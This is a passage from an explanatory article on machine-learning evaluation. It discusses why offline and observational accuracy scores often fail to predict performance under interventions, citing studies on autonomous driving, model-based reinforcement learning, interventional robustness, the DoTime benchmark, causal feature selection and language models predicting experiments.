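Changing the validation data raised the correlation between squared error and success the most. Recordings of expert driving rarely show what to do after a mistake, because experts stay on course. When the researchers added noise to the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries, the correlation rose to 0.54. Adding views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side instead raised it to 0.77. The models were the same, but the offline test now covered situations like those that arise when an imperfect model drives the car.

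In a later study, the improved error measures predicted driving performance less well under harder conditions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of a more advanced model on longer routes with more complex traffic. They scored driving by how much of the route the car completed, with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with this score was 0.56 for the measure that had picked the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, and 0.22 for another that Codevilla and colleagues had found promising.

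Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times with different parts of the network switched off at random and measured how much its predictions varied. The correlation between their score and driving quality was 0.69, and it rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separate networks.

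These correlations probably overstate how well any of the scores would distinguish between good driving models. To get a wider range of quality, Aich and colleagues included versions that drove with 10% to 30% of their units switched off. Many of the 82 versions shared a network or came from different stages of the same training run, so they were far from 82 independent tests. The new score combines several error measures with weights that the researchers optimized, and its advantage could shrink on models they didn't use to choose the weights. In tests with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, plain action error tracked overall driving quality better than uncertainty-weighted action error did.

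### Accurate models that lead to bad plans

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model that predicts how each action will change its surroundings, then uses the predictions to choose actions. Developers usually train the model to predict one step ahead. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) compared models' one-step accuracy with the reward that a controller earned by using them in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot.

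Models with better one-step predictions on recordings of expert performance tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. There was no clear trend on data that covered the full range of possible states. The researchers then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert level, and adjusted only its last layer to make the controller fail. The reward fell to 98, while the model's one-step accuracy on held-out data improved slightly.

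One cause of this mismatch is that small errors compound. If a model overestimates growth by 2% at each step, its prediction is 2.7 times too high after 50 steps. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still lists this among the main causes. Similarly, in Tolle and colleagues' brain simulations, long predictions from a starting state were a much better guide to a model's quality than its ability to reproduce a recording. Confounding doesn't explain the mismatch, since the model's inputs include both the action and the current state.

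Another cause is that a planner chooses the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to find the model's largest overestimates. Suppose a planner must choose among 1,000 plans worth between 0 and 10 points. One model is exactly right about 999 of them but predicts 12 points for a plan worth 0, so the planner chooses that plan. A second model underestimates every plan by 3 points. Its mean squared error is over 60 times as large, yet it leads the planner to the best plan. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) describe both possibilities and add that a controller may also never visit the states where a poor model is wrong.

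These experiments are old and used simple tasks, but the problem has persisted. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed several families of proposed solutions and wrote that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. Lambert and colleagues' partial remedy was to give more weight in training to states near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance.

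The driving results suggest using broader held-out data than expert recordings, because the models left the expert's path. For the pole balancer, the results suggest leaving out many of the possible states, because most of them never arise while it is working well. In both cases, the offline score was more informative when its data resembled what the system would encounter in use.

### Better observational accuracy, worse interventional accuracy

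*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows how choosing a model by observational accuracy can lead to picking the worse one. Sreekumar and Boddeti generated points on a plane in the shape of a windmill. Each point has two hidden yes-or-no features, A and B. A determines which blade the point is on, and B determines how far it is from the center. In the observational data, A causes B and the two are always equal, whereas a coin flip sets B in the interventional data.

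The task was to predict A from a point's position, which fully determines A. But the boundary for B is simpler, so a network can learn to detect B and use it as its prediction of A. The training set had 39,600 observational points and 400 interventional ones. Standard training weighted every point equally, while a resampled version gave the two kinds of data equal total weight.

Since B equals A in half of the interventional data, the results also reveal how well each network did when the features differed:

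interventional accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when A = B) + ½ × (accuracy when A ≠ B)

The accuracy when A = B should be the same as the observational accuracy, because the intervention doesn't change how A and B produce a point. That leaves one unknown:

| Training | Observational accuracy | Interventional accuracy | Implied accuracy when A ≠ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97% | 58.56% | 17% |
| Resampled | 93.24% | 68.65% | 44% |

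Always answering "yes" would be slightly more accurate than the standard network's 58.56%, because A is "yes" for 60% of points. Observational data could not reveal this fault because they contain no points where A and B differ (a lack of overlap). Resampling improved accuracy on such points by 27 percentage points but lowered observational accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points.

The two kinds of accuracy don't have to conflict, since a perfect network would score 100% on both. Observational accuracy fell here because the network relied less on B, which had perfectly predicted A, before it had fully learned the harder boundary. Sreekumar and Boddeti report that robustness improved further when they trained networks to keep their internal representations of A and B independent of each other on interventional data. They also saw improvements on face images and in detecting toxic comments.

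This experiment measures how well a network recognizes a feature after an intervention on another feature. The network doesn't have to estimate the intervention's effect, so its task is more like diagnosing patients after a change in treatment than choosing the treatment.

### DoTime

In *DoTime*, Thumm, Anthony and Chen (July 2026) tested predictions about the effects of interventions. Their software generates time series from random structural causal models for which the results of interventions are known. They trained two networks of the same size, one on interventional data and the other on observational data only, then had both predict an outcome after an intervention.

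For systems where back-door adjustment works, both networks had a similar root mean squared error, but the network trained on observational data got the direction of the effect right 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the network trained on interventional data. The gap was smaller for systems that required front-door identification (8 points) or an instrument (5 points). When Thumm and colleagues retrained the networks from three random starts, the network trained on interventional data was ahead every time for all three kinds of system.

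This result shows that even an interventional test can miss an important difference if it relies on squared error. It doesn't compare observational with interventional accuracy, because both scores come from interventional data. Suppose an intervention raises or lowers an outcome by 0.3, and unpredictable noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that always predicts a change of the right size, but gets its direction right 63% of the time, has a root mean squared error of 1.06. Getting the direction right 78% of the time lowers the error only to 1.04, even though someone deciding whether to intervene would care much more about the direction.

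The direction score also has a weakness. On DoTime's full set of eight kinds of system, the network trained on interventional data scored 66% and its observational twin 57%, but predicting the outcome's average before the intervention scored 67%. This amounts to predicting no change, so it shouldn't beat a model that has learned something about the effect. The score apparently also rewards predicting the outcome's usual level. With another generator, designed so that predicting the average would not work by default, the gap between the twins was only 2 to 5 points. On two other sets of systems, whose dynamics were unlike those in training, the twins scored almost the same.

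Thumm and colleagues also tested networks on two real systems after training them only on synthetic data. In Gamella and colleagues' wind tunnel, the networks predicted fan speed after an intervention with about half the error of repeating the last reading. But within each run, the predicted and measured speeds had an average correlation of only 0.12, because the networks predicted roughly the right level but not the fluctuations around it. For blood levels of the drug warfarin, four of five networks had correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with the measurements, but on average the error was hardly lower than from repeating the last reading. (The fifth network's correlation was about −0.87.) Ranking models by error could easily give a different order from ranking them by correlation.

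### A new population is not an intervention

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models built only from the causes of an outcome predict better in new settings. They used 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they trained models on data from some groups of people, hospitals or places and tested them on others. They compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features that, according to existing research, almost certainly affect the outcome.

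Models using all the features were more accurate than those using only the strict selection of causes in all 16 tasks, in both the old setting and the new one, within the margin of error. Adding possible causes to the strict selection improved accuracy, but the resulting models didn't beat those using all the features. In the five tasks with features that are effects of the outcome, adding these effects improved accuracy in the new setting. Training methods meant to find causal relationships did no better.

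This is strong evidence for usually using all the features to predict the same outcome in a similar population. It doesn't show that such a model can predict the effects of interventions. One of the tasks was to predict diabetes, which raises the risk of high blood pressure. Suppose that 10% of people in one region have diabetes, and that 60% of them have high blood pressure, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 18% of people with high blood pressure and 6% of people without it have diabetes. In a second region, where 20% of people have diabetes but the rates of high blood pressure in each group are the same, those figures are 33% and 12.5%. High blood pressure is still a useful sign of diabetes, despite the different probabilities, because diabetes raises the risk of it in both regions.

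If a drug brought everybody's blood pressure in the first region down to normal, the model would predict a 6% risk for everyone, as if the drug had prevented four in ten cases of diabetes, but 10% of people would still have it. Moving to another region changed how common diabetes was, while the drug broke the link between diabetes and blood pressure. In theory, causal predictors have the best worst-case accuracy under arbitrarily large interventions on the features, provided the model includes all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt point out that ordinary differences between populations need not be of this kind. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new setting only when the shift was strong.

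They suggest that the populations in such datasets may differ mainly in how common different kinds of people are. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best prediction for each kind of person doesn't change, and more features can only help. The restricted models also had much less information. The strict selection kept 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the resulting models did little more than predict the most common answer.

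In Gamella and colleagues' light tunnel, where the shift was an actual intervention, extra features made predictions worse. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the planned change will disturb the relationships that make the extra features useful.

### Language models that predict experiments

Language models seem to be a more serious counterexample. They learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, which involves no interventions. Yet Hewitt and colleagues and others have shown since 2024 that these models can predict the results of many randomized survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages or questions and compare their answers.

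This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observational data alone can determine. The text used to train language models includes textbooks, instructions, reports of experiments and everyday accounts of what happened after somebody did something. One sentence reporting that Y stayed the same when somebody set X to 2 would distinguish models A and B, which produce identical observational data. A language model that has learned from that sentence has learned from an intervention, even though it received the result as text.

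Testing the model on experiments published after its training would ensure that it hadn't memorized their results, but it could still have learned from similar experiments. If hundreds of published studies have tested how the wording of a message affects support for a policy, a model can predict the result of the next one by analogy. This is often what a researcher planning an experiment needs, and it is the same kind of generalization as predicting the effect of silencing a new gene from experiments on other genes. A harder test would use interventions unlike any that people have written about.

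Causal facts learned from text can also mislead a model when they don't apply to the case it is given. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described small causal diagrams to several models and asked whether one variable would still affect another after an intervention. GPT-4-turbo was almost always right when the variable names were random letters. They then used names from well-known cause-and-effect pairs. In two-variable diagrams, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 90% when familiar facts did not suggest an answer and 57% when relying on them led to the wrong one. Each figure rests on only 15 choices of names, and the models are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the drop. But a drop is what we would expect if GPT-4-turbo was partly recalling known effects instead of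 working them out from the diagram.

A correlation between the two kinds of score across language models wouldn't settle how much they learn from observational text. Larger models trained on more text would probably predict both words and the results of experiments better, which would produce a high correlation. They would also have been trained on more reports of experiments and have memorized them better. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without text about interventions, then score both on the same new experiments. Removing that text would be hard, because people describe the effects of their actions in almost everything they write.
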